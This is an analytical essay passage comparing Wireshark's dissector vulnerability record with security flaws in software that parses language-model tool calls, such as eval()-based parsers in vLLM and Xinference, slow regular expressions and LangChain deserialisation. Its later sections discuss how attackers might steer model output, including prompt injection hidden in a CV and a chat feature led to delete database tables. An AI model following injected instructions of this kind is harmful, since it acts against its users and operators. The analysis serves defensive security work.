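The OpenBSD developer's essay describes a design that could transfer to tool calls. Its main example is dhcpleased, which obtains a network address for an OpenBSD machine. One process receives messages from the network but doesn't parse them. A second parses them but can't open files or network connections. A third has root's permissions and sets the address but never handles the raw messages. An attacker who takes over the parsing process can only send the others short messages in a simple format.

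A harness could isolate a tool-call parser in the same way. It would send the model's text to a separate process with no access to the network, files or passwords, and that process would return a function name and arguments. The main process would then check the result and run the tool.

An overflow in a C++ parser would then give an attacker control of a process with little worth stealing, whereas an attacker inside the main process might find passwords for online services or other users' conversations. If a parser stalled, the main process could stop it after a second and report a failed call, while other users' requests continued.

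These protections don't catch a parser that misreads a tool call. The essay describes them as aimed at attackers who are already running their own code. A parser that treats an example as a real request is still running its author's code, and it does nothing a sandbox would block.

Suppose the example is a request to delete a file, and the model has used a real file name. The request names a function that the main process supports, its arguments are in the right form, and the user is allowed to delete the file. The main process therefore deletes the file, even though the sandbox has worked as designed.

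Wireshark has less of this problem because its dissectors produce a display for a person to read. A wrong display can mislead an engineer, but Wireshark doesn't act on it. A tool-call parser produces an instruction that the harness carries out, so a harmful call can still pass through the narrow channel out of the sandbox. dhcpleased has a milder version of the same weakness. If its parser misread an offered address, the process with root's permissions could set the wrong one.

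OpenBSD's tcpdump avoids the problem for files by fixing their names before the first packet arrives. A harness can sometimes do the same. If a user asks it to send one colleague a summary of a web page, the harness could fix the recipient before the model reads the page and reject any other address. This suits narrow tasks, but a general-purpose agent is useful largely because it decides what to do after reading something, so its user can't list every acceptable action in advance.

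For such an agent, the limits have to apply to the tools as well as the parser. The harness can confine deletions to one folder, keep copies of deleted files, or ask the user before doing anything irreversible. These measures reduce the damage from a wrong call whether a parser misread the text or the model followed instructions planted in a web page. However, if the code that displays the confirmation prompt parses the call differently from the code that runs it, the user may approve one action and get another.

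## How often Wireshark's dissectors fail, and how badly

The case for redesign depends on dissectors failing often and sometimes seriously. The OpenBSD developer who removed Ethereal in 2004 thought they did, and expected new protocols to keep adding security holes. That prediction can be partly checked against two decades of advisories.

### Advisories by year

Wireshark's developers number their advisories afresh each January, and Wireshark's public list of them goes back to 2006. These are the totals since 2012:

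| Year | Advisories |
|---|---|
| 2012 | 40 |
| 2013 | 68 |
| 2014 | 23 |
| 2015 | 60 |
| 2016 | 62 |
| 2017 | 49 |
| 2018 | 57 |
| 2019 | 22 |
| 2020 | 20 |
| 2021 | 22 |
| 2022 | 10 |
| 2023 | 29 |
| 2024 | 15 |
| 2025 | 8 |
| 2026, to 19 November | 149 |

The last figure comes from *Multiples vulnérabilités dans Wireshark* (CERT-FR, 2026), a notice from the French government's computer emergency team that lists numbers 111 to 149 for version 4.6.10. The year's total could still rise, since version 5.0.0 was out by 3 December (Markovic, *Upgrading to Wireshark 5.0.0?*, 2026).

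The project published about 53 advisories a year from 2013 to 2018 and about 18 a year from 2019 to 2025. It then published more in under eleven months than the 126 it had published in the previous seven years. At the end of 2025, before this increase, a reader of the list could reasonably have concluded that patching was working.

Counting advisories is an imprecise way to count flaws. The table starts in 2012 because the developers often put many flaws into one advisory before then. They published only three advisories in 2007, but the last one covers the release that fixed nineteen flaws. In 2010 they also wrote separate advisories for each version they still supported, so two advisories about DOCSIS, a cable-modem protocol, probably describe the same flaws.

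Some advisories still bundle several flaws. One from the summer of 2026 covers infinite loops in several dissectors and cites four bug reports, and at least four of the advisories in 4.6.10 cover "multiple" dissectors. The number of flaws fixed in 2026 is therefore higher than 149, but the titles alone don't show how much higher.

### What changed in 2026

Early in the year, versions 4.6.3 and 4.6.4 had seven advisories between them. Version 4.6.5, released at the end of April, had 43, which Wireshark's developers attributed in the release notes to "a recent trend in AI-assisted vulnerability reports". The next five releases, 4.6.6 to 4.6.10, had 1, 12, 28, 19 and 39.

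The developers repeatedly cited AI-assisted searches for flaws as the cause. For a talk at its July conference, Wireshark (2026) described an "AI vulnerability storm" that spring, when AI tools for finding flaws improved rapidly and people used them on all kinds of everyday software. *Wireshark 4.6.8 и 4.4.18* (2026), a news item on the Russian site LINUX.ORG.RU, reported that the developers linked August's high count to AI-assisted reports. In the notes for 4.6.10, the developers added a second cause, their own internal review.

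The share of advisories that came from AI-assisted reports is unknown, because those advisories aren't marked. "AI-assisted" could also mean anything from a researcher asking a model about one suspicious function to an automated scan of the whole program. But the timing is hard to explain without AI-assisted reports. The number of advisories rose about fourteenfold from 4.6.4 to 4.6.5, which is too sudden to be the result of people writing dissectors less carefully. New protocols don't explain the rise either, since the three releases with the most advisories, 4.6.5, 4.6.8 and 4.6.10, added none.

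### Whether the flaws were already there

The August release gives fairly direct evidence that the flaws were in Wireshark during the quiet years, as they must have been if people were simply searching harder in 2026. LINUX.ORG.RU reported that the developers also had to apply 25 of August's 28 fixes to 4.4, an older series they maintain alongside 4.6. The 4.4 series dates from 2024, and maintenance releases mostly repair existing code, so most of those 25 flaws were probably already in the program in 2024, when the project published 15 advisories all year.

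The developers had been looking for flaws in the meantime. Their release notes regularly list crashes found by fuzzing, including two from November 2025. Fuzzing is good at quickly finding inputs that crash a program, but it can miss a flaw that appears only when several fields hold particular values at once. Someone reading the code, with or without a model's help, can work out those values. The low counts before 2026 probably reflect what fuzzing and occasional outside reports could find, so they are poor evidence of how many flaws there were.

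The advisory count also leaves out some flaws the developers found. Version 4.6.2, from late 2025, fixed a stack buffer overflow in a file reader, but its notes list this as an ordinary bug, so the eight advisories of 2025 don't cover all of that year's memory errors.

This supports one part of OpenBSD's complaint, that many holes remained undiscovered. It is weaker evidence that the project keeps creating new ones at the same rate, because a flaw reported in 2026 may be fifteen years old. Measuring that rate would require tracing each flaw to the change that introduced it, and the advisories don't identify that change.

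Some dissectors do appear in advisories repeatedly. The one for Kafka, a system companies use to pass messages between programs, had two advisories in 2020 and has had one every year since except 2024. The developers have fixed crashes, excessive memory use and infinite loops in it, including an infinite loop in November 2026. The dissector for IEEE 802.11, the Wi-Fi standard, had at least four advisories in 2026. Fixing one flaw in a dissector evidently doesn't lead anyone to find the rest, though some of these flaws may be recent, since both protocols change over time.

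If AI-assisted searching will eventually clear the backlog, as a supporter of patching could argue, the advisory counts should fall as searchers run out of flaws to find. They hadn't fallen by November, when 4.6.10 had almost as many advisories as 4.6.5. But the developers had begun their own review by then, so the amount of searching had changed too.

Overlap between searchers would be a better guide. Suppose two people search the same code independently. One finds *a* flaws, the other finds *b*, and *c* of these are the same. A rough estimate of the total is

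*N* ≈ *a* × *b* / *c*

If two people search separately and find 40 and 30 flaws, with 20 in common, the estimated total is about 60, of which they have already found 50. With two in common, the estimate rises to 600. The method assumes all flaws are equally easy to find. People using similar AI models would tend to find the same easy ones, which would make the estimate too low. Wireshark's advisories don't record duplicate reports, so we can't tell from them whether nearly all the flaws have been found or most remain.

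### How serious the flaws are

Of the 43 advisories in 4.6.5, 27 describe crashes, 11 infinite loops and one a memory leak, in which a program fails to release memory it no longer needs. The remaining four, about 9 per cent, are labelled "crash and possible code execution". Wireshark's developers used that label once more in 4.6.9, making five of the year's first 110 advisories, or slightly under 5 per cent.

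CERT-FR lists remote denial of service as the only risk for the 39 advisories in Wireshark 4.6.10, but Linuxiac's *Wireshark 4.6.10 Packet Analyzer Fixes 39 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) also mentions a flaw that could disclose the contents of memory. The flaw is in the dissector for SCTP, a protocol that carries telephone signalling.

Heise online's *Network analysis tool Wireshark* also reports that most of the April release's flaws are rated "medium". The first entry in Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Wireshark* (2026) is fairly typical. The dissector for the cryptocurrency Monero can call itself without end. The bulletin's score for this flaw assumes that a user has to open a crafted recording. It assigns a high impact on availability and none on the secrecy or integrity of data, meaning that Wireshark stops working and the user has to restart it.

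The labels probably understate the danger in some cases. One of the April advisories is titled "iLBC audio codec crash", but Cybersecurity Help classifies the same flaw as a heap-based buffer overflow. The developers may have had good reason to expect only a crash, but a reader can't tell from the title that memory corruption was involved.

Several memory errors never received an advisory. The ordinary bug list for 4.6.5 has at least six entries that mention heap corruption or a buffer overflow, including ones in the dissectors for ISO 8583, which carries card payments, and for the encrypted protocol ESP. Some may be less serious than they sound, because testing tools often use "heap-buffer-overflow" for over-reads as well as overwrites.

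Another of the six is in dumpcap, the small program that captures packets and may run as root. The entry describes remote heap corruption in the code that parses a section header when dumpcap receives packets from another machine over TCP. This setup is unusual, and ordinary packets on a local network wouldn't reach the code. But the flaw shows that the privileged part of Wireshark also does a little parsing.

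The notes for 4.6.9 list two more flaws as ordinary bugs, although the Zero Day Initiative, which buys reports of security flaws from researchers, had submitted both with "Remote Code Execution" in their titles. One was in the dissector for LBMC, a messaging protocol, and the other was in the decryption of LoRaWAN, a radio protocol for sensors. Linuxiac found the LoRaWAN flaw among the ordinary fixes in 4.6.10 as well, so the first repair may have been incomplete. The security advisories for 4.6.9 therefore left out the two dissector flaws that reporters considered most dangerous in that release.

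### Whether severity has fallen since 2004

The best-known report from the Ethereal years, Esser's from March 2004, is mostly about buffer overflows. But Esser was a security researcher looking for that kind of flaw, so the report is a poor sample of Ethereal's bugs.

Guy Harris's review that August covered a more ordinary mixture of flaws, and one of the seven, or about 14 per cent, was definitely a buffer overflow. His sample is too small to show that the 9 per cent from April 2026 is an improvement, because one overflow more or less would have changed his figure to 29 per cent or zero. The three advisories from 2006 don't help, because each covers an entire release under a title such as "Multiple problems in Ethereal".

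Five of the 40 titles in 2012 mention a buffer overflow, and none from 2018 to 2025 do. This doesn't necessarily mean that overflows became rarer, because the developers also changed how they wrote titles. By the later years almost every title used a standard description such as "crash", "infinite loop" or "memory leak", and the iLBC example shows that "crash" can cover an overflow. The label "possible code execution" does not appear in any title from 2006 to 2025, so its appearance in 2026 doesn't show that such flaws are new.

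Dissector flaws probably have less severe consequences than they used to, regardless of how the flaws themselves have changed. Fewer people run dissectors as root and more systems randomise the layout of memory, though neither change came from how people write dissectors.

### Possible attacks and actual ones

"Possible code execution" is a judgement about what a flaw might allow. Demonstrating it requires building an input that takes control of the program, and attacking a user also requires getting that input to someone running a vulnerable version. The advisories in 4.6.5 and 4.6.9 don't report that anyone has done either.

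Wireshark's developers reported in the advisories for 4.6.8 that they knew of no practical exploitation. LINUX.ORG.RU cites the advisories for the code that reassembles fragmented packets, the RDP dissector, and the reader for pcapng, Wireshark's usual file format. Cybersecurity Help's score for the Monero flaw also includes the code for no reported exploitation. In 2014, bronson also wrote on LWN.net that he knew of no successful targeted attack on Wireshark.

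Victims may have missed some attacks, because a malicious capture file that crashed Wireshark could look like an ordinary corrupt one. But Wireshark is very popular and its flaws have been published for more than twenty years, so a large number of attacks would probably have left some trace.

AI-assisted searching makes flaws easier to find, which weakens an older argument for not worrying about them. In the LWN.net discussion, the commenter pizza thought that exploiting a flaw in an obscure dissector would take a carefully targeted attack. Part of the work was finding a usable flaw among thousands of dissectors. If outside researchers can now find dozens of flaws in a few months, attackers with similar tools can presumably do the same, and some users will still be running unpatched versions. Attackers still have to turn a flaw into a working attack and deliver it, which may remain the harder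 part.

### Which parts of the program fail

Dissectors account for 76 of the first 110 advisories of 2026, or about seven in ten. Three of the larger releases divide as follows, using the titles in the release notes, including Wireshark's notes for 4.6.8:

| Part of the program | 4.6.5 (April) | 4.6.8 (August) | 4.6.9 (September) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissectors | 32 | 16 | 13 |
| Readers for recorded files | 1 | 9 | 4 |
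| Audio codecs | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Shared dissection engine | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| sharkd | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Profile import | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 43 | 28 | 19 |

The file readers open recordings made by other tools, and the codecs let users play back recorded phone calls. sharkd is a version of Wireshark that runs in the background and answers requests from other programs. Profile import loads settings that another user may have shared.

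File readers went from one advisory in April to nine in August, probably because someone had started looking at them rather than because they had become worse in four months. The dissectors' large share of advisories may also partly reflect how much attention they get.

The April advisories only partly support the view that obscure protocols are to blame. Some concern dissectors for electricity meters, document scanners, storage-network switches and digital radio, but nine of the 32 concern protocols that are common on home or office networks: two each for SMB2 and TLS, and one each for RDP, HTTP, WebSocket, ICMPv6 and Wi-Fi. Wireshark covers 3,000 protocols, so these seven appear far more often than chance would suggest.

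One possible reason is that common protocols tend to be complicated and to have long dissectors, since developers keep adding support for new features. Another is that researchers are more likely to examine TLS than a protocol for electricity meters. Either way, turning off obscure dissectors, as Joerg Mayer proposed in 2004, doesn't let a user avoid the problem. Both of the April dissector flaws with possible code execution were in common protocols, TLS and RDP. Turning off the obscure ones would still have removed most of that month's dissector flaws, and probably the LBMC and LoRaWAN flaws for anyone who doesn't use those protocols.

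The advisories with the most serious labels are spread more widely across Wireshark's components than the advisories as a whole. Of the five with possible code execution up to September, two concern dissectors, two concern profile import and one concerns the Bluetooth audio codec. Replacing every dissector would have left the three flaws outside them in place. Adding the two Zero Day Initiative reports brings the dissectors' share to four of seven.

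Most of the code outside the dissectors, however, also turns untrusted bytes into structured data. This includes file readers, codecs and the engine's decompression routines, and most of the April flaws in these parts were crashes similar to those in the dissectors. The shared engine matters most for a redesign because a mistake there can affect every dissector that relies on it, as with the August flaw in the code that reassembles fragmented packets.

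## Security flaws found in software that reads model output

Tool-call parsers have a much shorter security record than Wireshark's dissectors, with few advisories. In the worst of these, the parser runs the model's text as a program, which is a simpler mistake than the memory corruption that makes some dissector flaws dangerous.

### Parsers that ran a model's text as code

Qwen3-Coder is a coding model from the Chinese company Alibaba. vLLM's developers introduced the flaw CVE-2025-9141 in July 2025 when they merged a tool-call parser for the model, according to Wiz's *CVE-2025-9141*.

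The flaw was in the step that converts arguments. A parser that finds the character 5 can pass it to the tool as a number or a string. The tool's description normally specifies the type of each argument. If the type was missing or the parser didn't recognise it, vLLM's parser passed the text to `eval()`, a built-in Python function that runs text as Python code and returns the result.

`eval()` works for ordinary values, such as turning the text of a list into a list, but it will also run code that reads files or starts other programs, with all the server's permissions. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2014* (2026), an entry in a public database of open-source flaws, explains that any authenticated user could run code on the server if they could get the model to write that code as an argument. How much an outsider can control a model's output is a separate question.

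Only vLLM servers running version 0.10.0 or 0.10.1 were exposed, and only if the operator had turned on automatic tool calling and selected the Qwen3-Coder parser. OSV lists the severity as 8.8 out of 10. Red Hat writes in *CVE-2025-9141* that it would have rated the flaw critical if an attacker had not needed a valid login. Red Hat's own products never contained the flaw.

vLLM's maintainers disclosed the flaw on 20 August 2025 and released the fix, version 0.10.1.1, the same day. The faulty parser had been in the code for about a month. That is a good result for patching, but the maintainers had also merged a parser that ran untrusted text as code, which Python programmers have long known to avoid. Python's standard library has a function that reads plain values such as numbers and lists without running anything.

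A year later, the same mistake turned up in Xinference, another program for running open models. Its parser for Llama 3 tool calls treated the model's output as a Python expression and passed it to `eval()`. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-61539* (2026) gives the flaw the maximum severity of 10, partly because an attacker needed no account. The flaw affected version 2.5.0 and all earlier versions, so it may be older than vLLM's, and the developers fixed it in version 2.7.0. As of August 2026, the record listed no known exploitation.

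Two cases are a small sample, but they resemble Esser's 2004 finding that eight Ethereal dissectors had the same kind of overflow. vLLM's fix did not protect Xinference's users because each project had written its own parser.

These flaws are also easier to exploit than an overflow in a dissector, because `eval()` runs an attacker's code directly. An attacker with an overflow still has to turn it into control of the program.

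### Patterns that take too long to match

Some tool-call parsers find calls with a regular expression, a compact pattern that describes the text to look for. Python's matching engine tries one way of fitting the text to the pattern, and if that fails, it backs up and tries another. When a pattern has one repeated part inside another, there may be many ways to divide the same text between them. The engine may try them all before it concludes that nothing matches. With two choices at each of *n* points, the number of combinations is

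2ⁿ

This is about a thousand for ten points and about a billion for thirty.

vLLM's parser for Python-style calls used a pattern like this from version 0.6.4 until the developers replaced it in 0.9.0. The advisory for the flaw, CVE-2025-48887, is OSV's *GHSA-w6q7-j642-7c25* (2025). It gives a severity of 6.5, because an attacker could stall the server but could not read or change its data.

In the advisory's timings, a text of 86 characters took 13 seconds to check, and a similar one of 102 characters took 319 seconds. At that rate of growth, adding another 16 characters would raise the time to about two hours. While the parser is stuck, the request may also hold GPU memory that other users need.

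The fix reduced the growth in checking time from exponential to quadratic, so doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the time. Going from 86 to 102 characters would now add about 40 per cent to the time instead of multiplying it by 24. The maintainers warn that the new pattern "may still be problematic". Models can write very long replies, and checking a text of 100,000 characters would still take a million times as much work as checking one of 100.

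This is close to what Sassaman and colleagues argued about matching the parser to the format. A tool call can contain lists within lists, which makes its format context-free, and a standard regular expression can't check that every bracket has a match. A programmer who tries to cover such a format with one pattern tends to write a complicated one, which is more likely to be slow.

OSV's *CVE-2025-71379* (2026) describes more slow patterns in vLLM, in the parser for Microsoft's Phi-4-mini model, the code for LoRA adapters (small add-ons to a model), and the part of the server that handles chat requests. They affected versions from 0.6.3 and before 0.9.0, and have a severity of 5.3 on a newer version of the scale. Version 0.9.0 fixed these flaws and the one in the Python-style parser, but this CVE record appeared in June 2026, almost thirteen months after the advisory for the Python-style parser.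 A count of vLLM's parser flaws in early 2026 would therefore have missed the Phi-4-mini flaw.

In April, *add* (jbuchananr, 2026) proposed a vLLM parser for Liquid AI's LFM2 models, because vLLM was returning their tool calls as ordinary text. LFM2 models also write Python-style calls. Google's automated code reviewer flagged the parser's pattern as a high-severity risk, again because of nested repetition. It recommended a simpler pattern, since the code already checked each call with Python's own parser.

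GitHub marks that comment as outdated, which usually means the author has since changed those lines. The tests listed with the proposal also include one for a time limit on matching. vLLM's maintainers merged the parser on 8 May.

The reviewer raised the problem before any user had the code, so supporters of patching could fairly count this as a success. But the new parser repeated a mistake that the maintainers had fixed a year earlier in a parser for a very similar format, even though its author reused their shared code for the rest of the job. Review was also thin in places, as the maintainer who approved the parser wrote that they had not tested it and assumed the author had.

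### Data that a framework mistakes for its own objects

GitLab's *CVE-2025-9141* (2025) classifies the Qwen3-Coder flaw as deserialisation of untrusted data. Deserialising means rebuilding a program's internal objects from stored text or bytes, which is dangerous when an attacker may have written the stored data. Agent frameworks, the libraries that many developers use to build a harness, do this too.

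LangChain is one of the most widely used frameworks for building software on language models. When it saves its state, it converts its objects to plain data and marks each one so that it can later tell them apart from ordinary content. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025), LangChain's saving functions did not check whether ordinary content already contained that marker. If it did, LangChain treated the content as one of its own objects when it loaded the data. An attacker could use this to extract secrets, such as the passwords a harness uses for online services. The flaw has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, and LangChain's developers fixed it in versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5.

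The OSV entry refers only to user-controlled data, but Cyata, the security company that found the flaw, connects it to model output. A model's reply can influence some of the extra fields that LangChain stores with each message, and LangChain may later save and reload those fields. Cyata considers this the most common route, more likely than an attacker supplying a saved file.

The tool-call parser may have worked correctly in such a case. The harm comes later, when another part of the program reads the same text for a different purpose. The cause is similar to that of the problem with Llama 3.2's unmarked tool calls, except that LangChain had a marker, which ordinary content could also contain.

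Deserialisation flaws in AI software are often unrelated to what a model writes. CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, published two notices covering a total of nine flaws in the inference engine SGLang. At least two involve pickle, a Python storage format that can contain instructions to run. In one, SGLang loads pickled messages from the network. CERT/CC describes the other as involving pickled data in a request to load a LoRA adapter. An attacker can send either kind of data to the server without involving the model.

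### Calls that parsers misread

Many parsing failures never receive an advisory because nobody was attacking anything. They show up when researchers test models and get implausible results.

*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that parsing errors lowered the score of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. The model solved 42 per cent of the tasks, although its published score was 62 per cent. The harness had misparsed some of the model's output, producing empty tool calls and calls to tools that did not exist. After the researchers fixed this, the score rose to 64.64 per cent. Each error also affected later steps, because the harness reported to the model that its call had failed, and the model then spent several turns trying to repair a correct call.

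The wrong parser can miss every tool call. *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-Coder in vLLM with the parser that vLLM's documentation lists for Qwen2.5 models. That parser extracted no tool calls from any size of the model. A parser from the user community, used with a matching template, extracted 196 out of 200. The researchers changed both at once, so the parser may not account for all of the improvement. With some mismatches of this kind, the server returns a success code and an empty list of calls, which is also what it returns when a model doesn't call a tool.

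llama.cpp failed more visibly in *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026). In a pilot run, it couldn't parse the tool calls of Llama-3.1-8B in 34 of 85 requests and returned a server error each time. In another test, it returned a call that was well-formed but had a character missing. llama.cpp was using a grammar to constrain the call, which kept the format valid but did not protect the content.

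An engine that streams a reply sends it in pieces as the model writes, and a parser's author may also wrongly assume that each piece contains one token. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that a piece can contain several, for example when the engine produces tokens faster than the next program can take them. Some of vLLM's parsers could emit invalid tool calls when a piece contained several tokens. Laguna's developers contributed improved versions to vLLM.

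The proposed LFM2 parser had a related fault. A human reviewer noticed that if a whole call and the sentence after it arrived in the same piece, the parser returned the call and lost the sentence. jbuchananr fixed this before the merge. Different authors wrote these parsers, but each had to handle streaming and made a wrong assumption about where one piece ends and the next begins. This is probably the best evidence that tool-call parsers share the weakness critics saw in Ethereal, where the same kind of mistake kept appearing in separately written code.

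Most of these errors lost or damaged a real call, which mainly makes an agent less reliable. They would matter more for security if an attacker could cause them or if they turned ordinary text into a call.

Disagreement between parsers has led to at least one security advisory in related software. NVD's *CVE-2026-27896 Detail* gives a severity of 7.0 to a flaw in the Go toolkit for MCP, a protocol that connects AI applications to tools. Before version 1.3.1, the toolkit accepted some non-standard messages that a security filter might have parsed differently. Those messages come from other software, not directly from a model, but a harness that sends tool calls over MCP depends on both ends parsing messages the same way.

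### How the flaws differ from those in dissectors

| Class of flaw | Wireshark's dissectors | Software that reads model output |
|---|---|---|
| Memory corruption | Buffer overflows, a few with possible code execution | None in the vLLM, Xinference and LangChain advisories above |
| Running input as code | Possible through memory corruption | Direct, through `eval()` in vLLM and Xinference |
| Stalling | Infinite loops, often from bad length fields | Slow pattern matching in vLLM |
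| Confusing data with objects | Not a typical dissector flaw | LangChain's saved state |
| Misreading | A wrong display for the user | Lost, damaged or invalid tool calls |

The first row follows mainly from the choice of language, since most of vLLM's parsers are written in Python. Memory corruption is still possible in llama.cpp's C++ parsers.

Inference engines as a whole still have memory errors. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Vllm package* includes two in compiled code that reads user input. One is a heap overflow in an image decoder, which attackers could reach with a malicious video. The other is in the loading of numerical data that users submit in place of text.

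Writing these parsers in a safer language therefore removed one class of flaw and left the others, much as Sassaman and colleagues had predicted. Python even makes one mistake easier, because a programmer can run text as code with a single function call, which takes more work in C.

Running the parser in a sandbox with a time limit would contain code that reaches `eval()` and stop slow matches, but it would not catch misread calls. It also would not prevent LangChain's flaw, which occurs after the parser has finished.

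### How common the flaws are

GitLab's list of vLLM advisories has 56 entries, and only one concerns a tool-call parser, the Python-style one. Most of the others concern images, audio and video, requests that exhaust the server's memory, or pickled data. The list omits the flaws in the Qwen3-Coder and Phi-4-mini parsers. With those added, tool-call parsers account for three of 58 entries, or about 5 per cent.

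That is a small share, but there are also few parsers to find flaws in. vLLM 0.13.0 had 28 tool-parser modules, so three flawed parsers is about one for every nine modules. Wireshark's dissectors accounted for 76 of the first 110 advisories of 2026, but Wireshark covers 3,000 protocols. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because people have searched the two programs for different lengths of time and with different effort, but they are not evidence that tool-call parsers are unusually safe.

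Wireshark's advisories rose sharply once people searched harder, so a low count can be misleading. People seem to have searched vLLM harder in 2026 too, since GitLab lists 37 advisories for that year and 18 for 2025. None of the 37 is in a tool-call parser. The closest is in code that converts token numbers back into text without limiting how many a caller can submit. Either the tool-call parsers have few serious flaws left, or the people searching were more interested in video decoders and shared memory, which can be attacked without getting a model to write specific text.

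Research on ordinary bugs in inference engines also traces very few to output handling. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) classifies 929 bugs from five engines, including vLLM and llama.cpp. It attributes 41 of them, about 4 per cent, to input or output handling. Most of these were on the input side, such as splitting a prompt into tokens incorrectly. Eight, less than 1 per cent of all the bugs, concerned output, with five in formatting it and three in turning tokens back into text. The study has no category for tool-call parsers.

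The data end on 1 December 2024, however, when tool-call parsing was new. The slow patterns in vLLM's parsers date from versions 0.6.3 and 0.6.4, which came out that autumn. Liu and colleagues also studied closed bug reports of all kinds, and most of the bugs were crashes or features that didn't work, with no attacker involved. Their study is good evidence that output handling was a minor source of problems in 2024, but it can't show how many problems the parsers added since then have caused.

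*Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested vLLM and SGLang for security flaws by sending many valid requests at once and varying their timing. It found 15 potential flaws, ten of which the engines' developers confirmed. In the most serious kind, one user's request contaminated another's answer through shared memory. None of the flaws it describes is in a tool-call parser, but the tests were not designed to produce unusual tool calls.

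*Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks* (Zhang, Zhang and Tan, 2026) examined 409 fixed bugs in five agent frameworks, including LangChain, and found a quarter of them in the layer that connects the framework to a model. That layer includes prompts and adapters for different models' interfaces as well as output parsers, so the parsers account for at most a quarter of the bugs. *When Agents Fail* (2026) has a separate category for output-format errors, in which a model's reply departs from the expected format and the parser fails on it.

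Zhang and colleagues also found that developers added a test for only 47 per cent of bug fixes in the layer that connects to models, a low rate compared with the rest of the code. Without a test, a later change can bring the same bug back unnoticed, and the author of the next parser has no example of the input that broke the last one.

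## Whether an attacker can control what a model writes

An attacker can exploit a flaw in a parser only if they can get the right input to it. With Wireshark, the attacker can write the packet themselves, so the difficulty is mostly in delivering it. A model writes the input to a tool-call parser, so an attacker has to influence the model. The view that network parsing is a poor guide to tool calls is based largely on this difference.

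### Why model output may be a different kind of input

The sender of a packet chooses every byte. They can include a length value that no real device would produce, test the packet on their own copy of Wireshark, and expect much the same result on any other copy of the same version.

A model writes one token at a time, giving each possible next token a probability based on the text so far. Its developers have trained it on correct tool calls, so after it writes an opening tag and a function's name, the most likely next tokens continue a correct call. To get unusual output, an attacker has to make it likely, and can do so only through the text the model reads. The model may shorten that text, correct it or refuse to repeat it, and may respond differently the next time. Engines that use constrained decoding also rule out tokens that would break the format.

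If this is right, a tool-call parser rarely receives input crafted to exploit it. Anyone who can steer a model precisely enough to exploit a parser can more easily make the model write a valid call that does harm. OWASP, a foundation that publishes security advice for software developers, gives an example in *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*. A user asks a chat feature that writes database queries for one that deletes every table, and the application runs it without checking. A better parser would not have prevented this, because the query is valid.

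OWASP's rankings fit this argument. Improper output handling, which means passing a model's output to other software without enough checks, was fifth in the 2025 list of ten risks for applications built on language models. It is last in the 2026 list, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. Excessive agency, the risk of giving a model too much power to act, rose from sixth to third, and prompt injection remains first. In a separate list for agents, which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises, misuse of legitimate tools is second and unexpected code execution is fifth. But the lists cover whole applications, so they are weak evidence about parsers.

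The argument also depends on how much harm the tools can do, because a parser flaw adds more to what an attacker can do when the developer has tightly restricted the tools. If a server's only tool is `get_weather`, an attacker with complete control of the model's calls can only look up the weather. If the same server has the flaw in vLLM's Qwen3-Coder parser, which ran some arguments as Python code, the attacker may be able to run programs with all the server's permissions.

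### Users who ask for particular text

The most direct way to make a model write particular text is to ask for it. Models generally do what their users ask, including repeating or reformatting text. People who run a model on their own computer would only be attacking themselves, but when customers share a company's server, one could use a parser flaw to reach the others' conversations.

OSV's entry for the Qwen3-Coder flaw assumes an attacker of this kind, who already has a valid login. The model's tendency to write likely text gives little protection here, because Qwen3-Coder is a coding model and code is among the most likely things for it to write in tool-call arguments.

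A user who calls an engine directly may also have written nearly everything the model reads. According to vLLM's documentation, the caller is responsible for defining the tools and supplying the context. The caller's settings determine whether the model-specific parser runs.

A model may still make mistakes when it copies text, but the user can ask again. Suppose an attack needs 200 tokens in an exact order, and the model has a 99 per cent chance of getting each one right. The chance of getting them all right is

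0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

If the attacker makes 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.13)²⁰ ≈ 0.94

These figures are invented, and real attempts may not be independent, since a model that refuses once will often refuse again. But they show that unreliable copying mostly delays the attacker, unless the operator notices the failed attempts or limits how many requests a user can make.

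OWASP compares unchecked model output to giving users indirect access to extra functions. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Insecure output handling*, a government guide, agrees and adds that the user may not be meant to control these functions. A user with an account is in a fairly similar position to a packet's sender, because they can choose enough of the output's bytes to matter, though not all of them.

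### Text from web pages and emails

An attacker without an account has to rely on prompt injection. David C explains the problem in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A recruiter's software might ask a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden a sentence telling the model to approve it. The candidate never uses the recruiter's software, but their text can affect what it does.

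Databases once had a similar problem, called SQL injection, in which text that a visitor typed into a web form could run as a database command. Programmers now prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it receives the developer's instructions and the candidate's CV as one stream of tokens and predicts what comes next. David C calls models "inherently confusable" and concludes that nobody may ever be able to prevent prompt injection completely.

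This makes prompt injection a plausible way to reach a parser, though a less direct one than sending a packet. The model has to read the attacker's text and then reproduce the relevant part where the flawed parser will process it. *Oops!... I Parsed It Again* (Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz, 2026) found that ten models copied malformed structure inside text arguments but did not reproduce it in the tool call itself.

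That result supports the third view for the engine's tool-call parser, because that parser has to find the call and its arguments. It is less reassuring for a tool that parses the text inside an argument, such as a database that receives a query. It also doesn't cover flaws that well-formed calls can trigger, such as the one in the Qwen3-Coder parser's code for handling argument values.

Requiring an account may also protect a server less than it appears to. If a logged-in user's agent reads a web page, whoever wrote the page can influence the model's output without an account. OSV's entry describes only the authenticated user, and an outsider would find it harder to get exact text into an argument, but the login requirement doesn't rule it out.

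Developers can make prompt injection less likely to succeed by training models to give instructions priority over text that merely looks like an instruction, or by marking outside text so the model can tell it apart. David C is more doubtful about blocking known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

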